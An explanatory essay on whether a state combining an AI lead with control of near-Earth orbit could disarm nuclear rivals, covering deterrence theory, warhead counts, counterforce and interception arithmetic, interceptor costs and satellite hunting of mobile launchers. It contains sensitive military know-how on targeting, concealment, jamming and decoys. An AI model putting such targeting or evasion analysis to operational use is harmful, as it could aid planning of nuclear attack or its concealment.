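# Whether orbital supremacy combined with advanced AI could yield a decisive strategic advantage on Earth

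## What would a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival require?

Nuclear deterrence, which discourages an attack by making nuclear retaliation its likely result, has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a state could escape it by combining a large lead in AI with control of the orbits close to Earth. They say such a state could find its rivals' nuclear weapons, destroy most of them and shoot down the rest. The term for what it would gain, a "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the literature on AI.

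### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one machine intelligence project could get far enough ahead of the others to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A state would have such an advantage if it led by enough to impose its will on all its rivals, including nuclear-armed ones.

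A decisive strategic advantage has to hold over all rivals. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and a state that disarmed China but left Russia's arsenal intact would have an advantage over China only. Domination also requires more than the power to destroy, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. North Korea, with roughly 60 warheads, can threaten terrible damage, but it can't dictate terms to the world. The entry adds that domination might require safety from any existing or future attack.

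Bostrom's nearest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. It could have built up its arsenal and threatened a first strike against any country that started a nuclear program. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favored this course. A gentler option was to give up the monopoly in exchange for a strong world authority over nuclear technology. The United States proposed a version of this in the 1946 Baruch Plan, but Stalin refused because he saw that the other powers could outvote the Soviet Union.

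Bostrom thinks the toll of conquest by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkable even in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. He contrasts this with a hypothetical country that could disarm every other at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged. That country would find a first strike far more tempting. A state attempting anything similar today would start from a worse position than the United States did in 1946, since its rivals already have the bomb.

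### Why a second strike stands in the way

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, called it the cornerstone of deterrence because striking first is suicidal as long as each side can still do unacceptable damage after being hit.

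A decisive advantage therefore depends on how much of the rival's arsenal would survive an attack, and even a small remainder matters a great deal. Russia has about 1,800 deployed warheads. An attack that destroyed 99 percent of them would leave about 18, most of them many times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb.

This is also why wealth and conventional strength give a state less leverage over a nuclear power than one might expect. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on anything Russia cares about enough. Contests between nuclear states depend less on the balance of power than on which side will run the greater risk. There is a limit to how far one state can pressure the other, somewhere around threats to its territory or the survival of its government.

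*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If only one country had AGI, it might win any conventional war, but it still could not safely invade a state able to destroy it in return. Goldstein and Salib conclude that whether AGI breaks deterrence matters more than who builds it first. They also acknowledge that nuclear deterrence has limits. America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable.

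### The forces that have to survive

States keep their nuclear weapons on four kinds of platform, and each poses a different problem for an attacker.

*Silos* are hardened underground launch tubes. Their locations are known, but according to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), destroying one requires almost a direct hit, ideally with a nuclear weapon. Silo missiles also react fastest, and their communications are the hardest to disrupt.

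*Mobile launchers* are trucks that carry and fire ballistic missiles. They are easy to destroy but hard to locate for long enough to hit. Russia and China rely on them. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not put up with nuclear missiles driving past their homes.

Ballistic missile submarines hide underwater for months, but they are vulnerable once an enemy locates them. Britain relies on them entirely and always has one at sea. France combines them with aircraft.

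*Bombers* can take off on short notice and turn back if the alarm proves false, but on the ground they are exposed.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), has the newest full set of warhead counts. The estimates below are for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads sit on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the stockpile also includes those in storage.

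| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Stored warheads | 1,930 | 2,604 | 586 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Total including retired warheads | 5,042 | 5,420 | 620 |
| Launchers for intercontinental missiles | 400, all silos | 324, silos and mobile | 475, of which 132 mobile |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
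| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |

The American figure for deployed warheads includes about 100 bombs at bases in Europe. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists page, listed those bombs separately, so its headline world total was 3,912 deployed warheads, compared with SIPRI's 4,012. The page now gives 2026 counts.

China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, but 320 of them are silos in three new fields, and the Pentagon's 2025 assessment estimated that only a little over 100 of those held missiles. (China also has about 300 mobile launchers for the shorter-range DF-26, of which perhaps a third have a nuclear role.) *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that China stores nearly all its warheads apart from the launchers,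 so a missile in a silo may not carry one. The storage sites, and the routes from them to the launchers, would therefore also be targets for an attacker.

The Chinese total is uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues could match the Pentagon's estimate of more than 600 warheads to the forces they observed only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The American and Russian totals are also becoming less certain because New START, the treaty under which the two countries exchanged data, expired in February 2026 with no replacement.

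The number of warheads on a submarine varies widely by country. Winter-Levy spoke of as many as 200 on one boat, while the SIPRI estimates imply 80 to 100 on an American submarine in normal times, about 64 on a Russian one and 12 on a Chinese one. Missing one submarine would still be a catastrophe for the attacker, but its scale would depend a good deal on which country's submarine it was.

A state can also protect its missiles by launching them when sensors detect an incoming attack, before it lands. This is called launch on warning. It isn't strictly a second strike, because the state fires before it is hit, but an attacker still has to defeat it. Because a false alarm could trigger a launch, Russia and the United States require two independent kinds of sensor to detect an attack before they authorize one. China seems to be building a similar system. The Pentagon says China has at least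 three early-warning satellites, which can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command center within three to four minutes.

### Three ways to remove a second strike

Lalwani and Winter-Levy distinguished three routes in their interview with 80,000 Hours.

An attacker could destroy its rival's nuclear weapons. Strategists call an attack on nuclear weapons and their command systems, rather than cities, "counterforce". A counterforce attack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate is a "splendid first strike". The attacker would have to locate every submarine and mobile launcher, and hit them and every silo at nearly the same time, because any surviving weapons could be used to retaliate.

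The second route is to cut the rival's chain of command. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications through which a state decides on and orders nuclear use. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists the functions involved, from assessing an attack and consulting on a response to carrying out the decision or calling it off. If the order never reaches the crews, the missiles aren't launched, but they remain intact, so the attacker has to keep the chain broken until it has dealt with the weapons some other way.

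The third is to block the missiles in flight, with defenses good enough that the rival's threat to retaliate stops being credible.

These routes can share the work. Suppose a rival has *W* warheads ready to use. The attacker destroys a fraction *d* of them, a fraction *c* of the survivors never receive an order, and defenses stop a fraction *b* of those that fly. The number that arrive is

$$W(1-d)(1-c)(1-b)$$

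Suppose a rival has 1,800 warheads. A strike that destroys 95 percent of them leaves 90. If the rival's command network still works and missile defenses stop 90 percent of those, 9 get through. Neither the strike nor the defenses would come close to being enough alone. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the strike, the disruption of command, and the defenses as independent, which they may not be. A rival that sees its command network failing might launch many of its warheads before most of the strike has landed.

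A leader would also have to trust the AI's assessment. Lalwani asked listeners whether a president would accept without question an AI system's claim to know, with complete certainty, where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Pimpale adds that the nuclear taboo might hold a leader back. Even a perfect strike with Cold War weapons would probably have killed tens of millions of people through fallout, and leaders on both sides had serious scruples about that. Some strategists seek only to reduce the harm a rival's weapons can do, and they dispute how much leverage such "damage limitation" would bring.

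### What a satellite in low orbit can see

Low Earth orbit extends up to about 2,000 km. No satellite can hover there. A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls, and its altitude fixes the speed it needs. The time for one circuit is

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{a^3/\mu}$$

where *a* is the distance from the center of the Earth and *μ*, about 398,600 km³/s², expresses the strength of Earth's gravity. At an altitude of 500 km this gives a circuit of about 95 minutes, at 7.6 km per second. An observer on the ground has the satellite above the horizon for 12 minutes or so at best. By the time it comes round again the Earth has turned, and at the equator its track has moved some 2,600 km to the west.

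A satellite can stay above one point on the ground only at about 36,000 km over the equator, where one orbit takes a day. That is 72 times as high as a 500 km orbit, so the same telescope gives a picture 72 times coarser and the same radar receives an echo about 27 million times weaker. Detailed observation therefore requires a low orbit, where the satellite moves relative to the ground.

Constant coverage from low orbit therefore takes many satellites, each handing over to the next. A satellite at 500 km is at least 30 degrees above the horizon, high enough to see past most hills and buildings, for places within about 730 km of the point beneath it. That circle covers about a third of one percent of the Earth's surface, so watching everywhere at once would take more than 300 satellites, since the circles must overlap to leave no gaps. Watching a single country would not take many fewer.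 China covers less than 2 percent of the Earth's surface, and at any moment most of the fleet would be over somewhere else. The same geometry applies to satellites that carry weapons.

Nuclear forces already depend on satellites for warning, communications, navigation and imaging. Callum Gaskell, in RUSI's *The Impact of Ukraine on Space Security and Nuclear Deterrence*, traces much of this to the early Cold War. Sputnik's flight in 1957 alarmed the American public, but officials privately welcomed the precedent it set for flying over other countries, because they wanted reconnaissance satellites to find nuclear targets. Satellite communications developed because high-frequency radio was unreliable for commanding nuclear forces. In the current war, imaging satellites and GPS-guided weapons have let Ukraine find and hit targets deep inside Russia. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds an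 image from a moving satellite or aircraft, works at night and through cloud, so darkness and cloud no longer hide launchers.

### Orbital supremacy

Orbital supremacy means being able to use near-Earth orbit freely while denying that use to rivals. The US Space Force has a similar goal, which it calls space superiority. In *USSF defines path to space superiority in first Warfighting framework*, General Chance Saltzman, the service's chief, described its purpose as securing freedom of movement in space for American forces and denying it to adversaries. *Space Force Doctrine Document 1* (2025) explains that denial matters because an adversary's satellites let it target ships, aircraft and ground forces from over the horizon, before they reach the fight.

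Having the most satellites doesn't amount to orbital supremacy. Ten thousand satellites don't by themselves stop a rival's three warning satellites from reporting a launch. Companies also own many of the satellites in a national count. In *The Space-Nuclear Nexus and the U.S. Private Sector*, Ayala Arboleda describes private firms moving from building satellites to operating them for military clients, so a government may not have free use of everything launched from its soil. The power to wreck an orbit for everyone isn't supremacy either, because the state that used it would lose its own satellites too.

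Altitude complicates the definition further. Most imaging satellites are in low Earth orbit, but navigation satellites orbit at around 20,000 km, and most satellites that give missile warning or carry nuclear orders are higher still. A state could therefore control all of low Earth orbit without affecting a rival's warning system.

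## How could an AI lead and control of orbit together disarm a rival?

The case for a disarming attack combines four systems, none of which has to be perfect. Satellites find the rival's missiles, submarines and mobile launchers, and AI sorts through the images faster than human analysts could. Accurate weapons destroy most of what the satellites find. Interceptors, in orbit and on the ground, shoot at the missiles that survive. Meanwhile, the attacker disables the rival's satellites, so the rival's leaders can see less of the attack and have fewer ways to send orders.

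### How each part helps the others

Without missile defenses, an attacker would have to destroy every one of its rival's submarines, but good defenses could intercept the missiles from one it had lost track of. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes this argument in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026), a longer companion to the article on AI and deterrence. Missile defense is the only part of the attack that deals with targets the other parts miss, so the better it is, the more misses the attacker can tolerate.

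The strike also makes it easier to intercept the missiles that survive. Pimpale thinks defending against an intact arsenal the size of Russia's or America's is probably implausible, but after a strike the interceptors might face only a few dozen missiles. The crews firing them would be scattered and out of touch with one another, and few would have weapons to shoot down the satellites overhead. Mobile launchers would be the easiest to deal with, since each carries one missile and so can't fire a salvo.

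Cutting the rival's satellite links gives the attacker more time. Once mobile launchers leave their bases, their crews depend on communications satellites and high-frequency radio, which nuclear explosions can black out. Pimpale estimates that crews who lost both might wait hours for an order, and the attacker could spend those hours hunting for the launchers rather than having to hit everything within minutes. The satellites orbit so high that the rival would see a missile coming from the ground long before it reached them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that doubts a strike could succeed alone, considers a strike combined with missile defenses plausible, because the defenses would only have to stop the missiles that survived the strike.

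Orbital interceptors would also make a first strike harder, even though they would allow it to be less perfect. A strike is easiest in peacetime and without warning, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a handful of submarines at sea. But nobody can hide a large fleet of interceptors in orbit. A rival that watched one go up over several years would have strong reason to disperse its launchers and keep more submarines on patrol.

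### What gets through

Suppose a rival has 400 missiles and a strike destroys 95 percent of them, leaving 20. Suppose also that the defenses stop each of those 20 with a probability of 95 percent, and that each interception succeeds or fails independently of the others. On average one missile gets through. The chance that none does is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So at least one missile arrives nearly two times in three. For a 90 percent chance that none arrives, the defenses' failure rate per missile would have to fall from one in 20 to about one in 190.

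A better strike relaxes that standard quickly:

| Share of 400 missiles destroyed | Missiles left | Chance that none gets through, at 95% per missile | Rate per missile needed for a 90% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 13% | 99.7% |
| 95% | 20 | 36% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 4 | 81% | 97.4% |
| 99.75% | 1 | 95% | 90% |

The attacker could also fire two interceptors at each missile. If each has an independent 95 percent chance of hitting, both miss only once in 400 attempts, and the chance of stopping all 20 missiles rises to about 95 percent. The price of interceptors therefore matters a great deal to the argument, and so does their timing. A missile that releases four warheads before it is hit becomes four targets. If all 20 missiles do this, and one interceptor is fired at each warhead with the same 95 percent chance, the chance of stopping all 80 warheads is under 2 percent.

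These figures all assume independence, which is doubtful. Suppose 80 of the 400 missiles are on five submarines, 16 on each, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each submarine before it fires. On average, four of those missiles survive, but because each submarine's missiles survive or sink together, there is a 77 percent chance that none survives and a 23 percent chance that at least 16 do. A surviving submarine would launch its 16 missiles from one patch of ocean, about one a minute, so a defense sized for four missiles scattered around the world would have too few interceptors within reach.

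Interceptors can also fail together because they share a design, software and often the same tracking satellites. If there is a 5 percent chance that one kind of decoy fools them all, no number of interceptors can raise the chance of stopping every missile above 95 percent, because later shots would miss for the same reason as the first. An attacker might also use the same satellites to find launchers and guide interceptors, so a rival that blinded them would weaken both the strike and the defense. Layers of defense are good at catching scattered misses, but not those caused by a flaw the layers share.

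### From the high ground to superintelligence

Armies value high ground because troops on it can see farther and fire downhill. Within months of Sputnik, American politicians were describing orbit in similar terms. Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, told fellow Democrats in January 1958 that control of space meant control of the world. In 1982 *High Frontier*, a study by the retired general Daniel Graham, proposed putting missile interceptors in orbit. A year later Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program that went on to study such interceptors. Authoritative Chinese sources now describe space as the "ultimate high ground", according to the Hoover Institution's *Space Power*.

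The comparison to high ground is limited because an army can stay on a hill, while a satellite in low orbit keeps moving. The Hoover Institution's own rough theory is that space power consists mainly of controlling information and connections rather than holding a position. That fits half of the disarming argument well, since satellites find the targets and cutting the rival's satellite links slows its response. The other half depends on interceptors, which are closer to the old idea of firing downhill and are hampered most by the constant motion.

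In the late 1980s, an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for B-2 bombers to attack Soviet mobile launchers. Geist and Lohn (2018) describe the project in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a report on three workshops that the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, ran in 2017.

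The workshops didn't settle whether AI could find a rival's retaliatory forces. A group made up mostly of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. A second group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one neural network learns to make fakes that fool another. The group thought that most machine learning is inherently open to such deception, so states would use it to hide their launchers. Officials at the last workshop suggested attacking the sensors and communications instead of the AI. Geist and Lohn allowed that AI could, in an extreme case, make nuclear war winnable. But they set aside superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because they thought it would change the world so much that nuclear strategy would hardly matter.

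Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made superintelligence central to the argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the series much of the credit for bringing the idea of a decisive advantage into AI policy. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a couple of years would be enough to neutralize an adversary's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would locate submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones inside the adversary's country would sabotage its nuclear forces, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

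Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. This shows what such a lead can do in a conventional war, but it is weaker evidence about nuclear war, where one warhead in a hundred getting through can destroy a city. Aschenbrenner also cites the Iranian attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent of about 300 drones and missiles. That was an excellent result against conventional explosives, but if the roughly three that got through had carried nuclear warheads, they would have caused a national catastrophe.

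*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives a more specific example of how faster science might upset deterrence. In its thought experiment, AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would be out of date before its first deployment. The paper lists whether and when AI will speed up militarily important science as an open question. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary interviewed for the paper, thought the effect on armed forces would depend mainly on how well they absorbed the technology.

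### Is cost the only obstacle?

In a June 2026 article, Pimpale lists six requirements for a disarming attack. The attacker must suppress launch on warning, find and destroy the submarines, find and destroy the mobile launchers, destroy every silo, stop the missiles that survive, and overcome the nuclear taboo. Pimpale says that meeting them all has been too expensive, not physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or new physics.

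This isn't quite right for submarines or the nuclear taboo. Pimpale's own longer essay lists limits on detecting submarines that money can't remove. For instance, clouds and sea ice block lasers, and a submarine's magnetic signal fades with the cube of distance. The nuclear taboo isn't a cost either, and Pimpale's answer to it is more accurate missiles. A missile that lands within 50 meters of its aim point could destroy a silo with a 5-kiloton warhead, about a third the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and one that lands within 10 to 15 meters would need only 0.3 kilotons. Pimpale thinks this could cut deaths from millions to tens of thousands. That would ease one moral objection, but a leader would still have to order hundreds of nuclear explosions in another country.

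The economic argument concerns the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's example, a rival can add a missile for $1 million, but the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender loses the arms race. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, the defender would spend 10 cents for every dollar the rival spends. But that would require a hundredfold cut, and the tenfold cut that Pimpale forecasts would only bring the two sides level.

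To estimate how much of the cost AI could remove, Pimpale looked at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development, mostly for engineers' pay but also for some propellant, hardware and test facilities. Another 21 to 22 percent goes to administration, sales and legal work, nearly all of it cognitive labor. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to producing and launching the rockets, which includes welders, technicians and purchased materials as well as quality and test engineers.

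If AI did all the research, development and administration at no cost, total spending would fall by a factor of two to three, because production would still have to be paid for. A tenfold fall would also require production to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale also cites an index by Edward Felten and colleagues that puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. That suggests AI could do much of the work, but the index doesn't measure how far prices would fall.

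Extrapolating from the two companies may also overstate the saving for a huge military program. Rocket Lab's spending includes work on future rockets, whereas a state building 100,000 identical interceptors would spread the design cost over so many units that it would add little to the price of each. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, a camera used to determine which way a satellite is facing. One can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost a few thousand, because makers sell few of them and must recover design and testing costs from each sale. A very large order would lower that price with or without AI.

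Pimpale's longer essay estimates that a fleet of 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost about $20 billion, half for building them and half for launching them. That assumes $100,000 per interceptor and launch at $100 per kilogram. The 1980s version, Brilliant Pebbles, would have cost $0.9 to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money, and launch now costs around $1,600 per kilogram. With interceptors of 1,000 kg each, as Pimpale assumes, and $1.2 million as a middle figure for the old price, the totals work out as follows:

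| | Launch at $1,600/kg | Launch at $100/kg |
|---|---|---|
| **$1.2 million per interceptor** | $280 billion | $130 billion |
| **$100,000 per interceptor** | $170 billion | $20 billion |

Cheaper manufacturing alone saves less than half of the total, even if we attribute the whole reduction to AI. Cheap launch alone saves slightly more, though this saving depends on reusable rockets. The rest of the saving requires both cheaper manufacturing and cheap launch.

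The same limits apply to ground-based interceptors. Pimpale expects the price of one to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, but suspects that a company like SpaceX could already build it for a quarter of today's price, so AI would account for about a sixfold drop. Each interceptor also needs a silo that costs $21 million, mostly for manual labor and materials. Unless several interceptors share a site, the total cost of each falls from $91 million to $24 million, which is less than a factor of four.

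The delay from testing is harder to estimate. Pimpale accepts that even an unlimited supply of AI engineers would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. He also accepts that making hundreds of thousands of reliable interceptors depends on factory know-how that nobody has written down.

The cost comparison looks even worse for the attacker if the rival fires a salvo. Pimpale supposes that stopping one missile takes 10,000 interceptors in orbit, since most are out of reach at any moment, and that each further missile fired from the same place takes another 10,000. At $200,000 per interceptor, including launch, that is $2 billion per missile. Striking the rival's missiles beforehand helps. If the strike destroys 95 percent of them, the rival has to build 20 more for one more to survive. Even so, each of those 20 would have to cost $100 million to match the attacker's spending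 on interceptors, before counting the weapons needed to destroy the other 19. Missiles fired from widely separated places would be much cheaper to stop, because different interceptors could reach each one.

A rich state can still afford an unfavorable cost ratio. The United States could spend $15 for every dollar Russia spends and use the same share of its national income. Even the $280 billion fleet would cost about a third of one year's American defense budget. The accounts give good reasons to think AI would make such systems cheaper, but much weaker reasons to think AI alone would invert the ratio. The United States might not need it inverted against Russia, but China's economy is far larger than Russia's, and China has its own AI industry, which would cut its costs too.

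### Everything at once, the first time

Skeptics accept that AI would improve each part of the system, but doubt that anyone could be sure enough of the whole system to use it. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Lalwani and Winter-Levy for 80,000 Hours, they think an attacker can't test a first strike, or the malware for one, on the actual target. The attacker can fire interceptors at its own missiles and practice finding its own submarines, but it can't learn in advance how the rival's crews will behave when their radios go dead, or which decoys the rival is holding back.

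Even the parts that a state can test would take a lot of testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that a defense fails less than once in 200 attempts, roughly the standard in the example of 20 missiles, the state would need about 600 tests in a row without a failure. Those tests would include only the decoys its own engineers had thought of. The sensors, strike weapons, interceptors and attacks on communications would also all have to work together on their first day of use, with no second attempt. Lalwani and Winter-Levy argue that a strike that is 95 percent effective would not change the stakes.

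A supporter can answer that the attack need never happen. Pimpale suggests that if the attacker built the system openly, a rival that saw no chance of retaliating might give in without a fight. Geist and Lohn likewise think that states might back down in a crisis merely because they fear such a capability exists. The rival would then face doubt too, because it couldn't be sure that its missiles would get through. But Geist and Lohn add that a frightened rival might fire its weapons before it lost them.

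An attacker could be more certain of disarming some rivals than others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* judges that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China could use its own AI to keep improving its retaliatory forces, leaving the outcome uncertain. The essay considers Russia more exposed in the long run because Russia has almost no capacity to compete in AI, but expects economic decline to damage Russia more than a first strike. It considers the smaller nuclear powers much easier to disarm because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them.

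## Could satellites and AI find every mobile missile and submarine?

An attacker needs to find a missile silo only once, because it never moves. Mobile launchers and submarines are harder to target, since the attacker has to find each one and track it until a weapon arrives. On land, the attacker would rely mainly on radar satellites. These would help much less at sea, because radar can't reach a submerged submarine and the search depends mainly on sound.

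### Finding a truck from orbit

Cameras in orbit take the sharpest pictures, but adversaries have often used bad weather to hide from them, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site.

A synthetic aperture radar satellite illuminates the ground with its own pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes as if one antenna several kilometers long had received them. The picture can show a large truck from hundreds of kilometers away. But the method is designed for stationary scenes, so it works best on parked launchers, while a moving truck smears across the picture or appears in the wrong place.

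Moving-target radar relies on the Doppler effect. An echo from an approaching truck has a slightly higher frequency than one from the ground around it. *Seize the Highest Hill*, an article in the *Air & Space Power Journal*, says radars can use this to pick out moving objects at hundreds of miles. Detecting them is harder from orbit because the satellite moves at 7.6 km per second. With a 10-meter antenna and a 3-centimeter wavelength, ground at the edges of the beam seems to approach or recede at up to about 40 km/h, so a slow truck blends in. Engineers can subtract much of the ground's echo by using several receivers, but the extra receivers make the satellite bigger and more expensive. Even then, a truck that stops, or drives straight across the radar's line of sight, produces no Doppler shift.

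A tracking system would therefore need both kinds of radar, one to follow launchers on the road and the other to find them when they stop.

### How far a launcher gets between looks

Revisit time is the interval between one look at a place and the next. A launcher that drives at speed *v* and goes unseen for a time *t* could be anywhere within a circle of area

$$A = \pi (vt)^2$$

A mobile launcher travelling at 60 km/h could be anywhere within about 314 square km after 10 minutes unseen. After an hour, the area is about 11,300 square km, roughly the size of Jamaica. The area grows with the square of the time between observations, so halving that time cuts the area to a quarter.

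Roads greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. A Soviet SS-25 missile and its vehicle weighed more than 100 tons, so only certain roads could carry them. If the launcher is on a road with no turnings, then 10 minutes after it was last seen it must be somewhere along 20 km of that road. A dense road network increases the number of places it could be and brings more traffic. An attacker who saw one heavy truck before a gap in satellite coverage and six after it has to work out which is the launcher.

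### A simulated hunt

*Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis in nuclear engineering, models this hunt from satellite detection to attack. MacDonald designed a set of radar satellite constellations and ran many randomized trials to estimate how often each would detect launchers. A second model tracked how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and a third assigned weapons to cover the areas where launchers might be. MacDonald then simulated attacks on a major nuclear power and a smaller one to find how many satellites the attacker would need.

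The answer was 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Constant coverage from 500 km takes far more, at least 300, but higher orbits and shallower viewing angles reduce the number. A satellite at 1,000 km that works down to 10 degrees above the horizon covers about ten times as much ground, though hills and trees block more of its view.

MacDonald also found that the rival could defeat such a system with countermeasures that were cheap or already available, and concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to undermine mobile missiles. The countermeasures support that conclusion better than the price does. At a few hundred billion dollars for 50, each satellite would cost several billion. Cheap launch and the cost cuts that Pimpale expects from AI could both greatly reduce that price, but the satellites still couldn't see into tunnels.

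The United States and China each have far more than 50 surveillance satellites, but few, if any, are known to do what MacDonald's model requires. The US National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has launched more than 200 since 2023 and keeps most details of their sensors secret. In 2026 SpaceX won a $4.16 billion contract to build satellites that track moving aircraft, and the Space Force wants them in orbit by 2028. The United States is also developing satellites to track ground vehicles, which are harder than aircraft to separate from the ground's echo because they move much more slowly.

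China had more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance in 2025, by the Space Force's count. One of them, Ludi Tance-4, carries an imaging radar about 36,000 km up, where it can keep a large region in view. Its images show details down to about 20 meters, so a launcher would appear as little more than a single dot.

### What AI adds on land

AI can sort images faster than people, combine evidence from different sensors and predict where a launcher will go next. Sorting helps less when there are more ordinary trucks on the roads, because the system will mistake some of them for launchers. Suppose 100 launchers share the roads with 100,000 other heavy trucks, and an AI system recognizes 99 percent of the launchers but mistakes 1 percent of the other trucks for launchers. It would identify about 1,100 vehicles as launchers, and about 1,000 of them would be ordinary trucks.

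If a second sensor, equally good and independent of the first, has to agree, the false reports fall from 1,000 to about 10, though the system now misses two launchers instead of one. But if the defender puts out 200 decoys, each with an even chance of fooling both sensors, they add about 100 false targets, and the system again can't reliably tell which targets are real. The sensors' errors were independent for ordinary trucks, but they aren't for decoys, which the defender designs to fool all the sensors at once.

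To predict where mobile missiles will go, an AI system could study years of patrols and learn which roads and hiding places each crew prefers. That would narrow the search for as long as crews kept their habits. If commanders chose routes at random, the system could learn only which roads can support a launcher's weight.

### The case that launchers are easier to find than they look

Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, think the 1991 Gulf War is a misleading guide to hunting mobile nuclear missiles. Skeptics often cite that war because coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles without a single confirmed kill of a launcher. But the United States had not mapped the Scuds' launch sites and hiding places beforehand. Iraqi crews also gave away little by radio because they got their orders by landline and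 courier, and a government is unlikely to accept such loose links to its nuclear forces. A Scud is less than half the weight of Russia's SS-25 nuclear missile, and pilots took few risks to destroy a weapon that did not threaten the United States.

Long and Green put more weight on intercepted signals than on pictures. A launcher travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support truck and guards, and the people in the convoy talk to one another. Satellites alone can narrow a transmitter's location only to an area several kilometers across. But an eavesdropper who can read the messages and knows which clearing "Location XYZ" refers to can locate the launcher exactly. Western press reports, which a Russian officer later cited, claimed that the United States found Soviet rail-mobile missiles this way in the 1980s.

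Newer tools could add to this. Long and Green list stealthy high-altitude surveillance drones, tracking tags, and ground sensors small enough to disguise as rocks. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) argued that cyber technology was radically improving the search for these missiles.

This is good evidence that satellite coverage alone doesn't settle the question, but weaker evidence of how well the tracking worked. The government blacked out two pages on mobile missiles in the declassified history of the National Security Agency, so Long and Green infer much of the success from hints. The United States canceled its most ambitious tracking drone of the period before fielding it. The official requirement in the 1980s was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the Soviet mobile force, which would have been valuable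 for limiting damage but is much less than a disarming strike requires.

### Hiding on land

Crews can park launchers under bridges, in sheds or beneath netting. Netting with metal fibers scatters or absorbs radar, which passes through ordinary camouflage netting. Inflatable or wooden decoys with metal reflectors can produce a radar echo like a launcher's, and old trucks can imitate its convoy.

Jamming also favors the defender. A radar pulse spreads out on the way down and its echo spreads out again on the way back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, while a jammer's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square. A transmitter small enough to fit on a truck can therefore drown out the echoes around it. Jamming reveals that somebody is hiding something, but the defender can also jam over empty forest to mislead the searcher.

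Satellites keep to predictable orbits, so launcher crews can work out when the next one will pass. If passes were 10 minutes apart, a launcher could drive up to 10 km from one shelter to another between them. If ten shelters were within reach, the attacker would have to target all ten. For China's 132 mobile intercontinental missile launchers, that would mean targeting 1,320 shelters, compared with 1,770 deployed American warheads.

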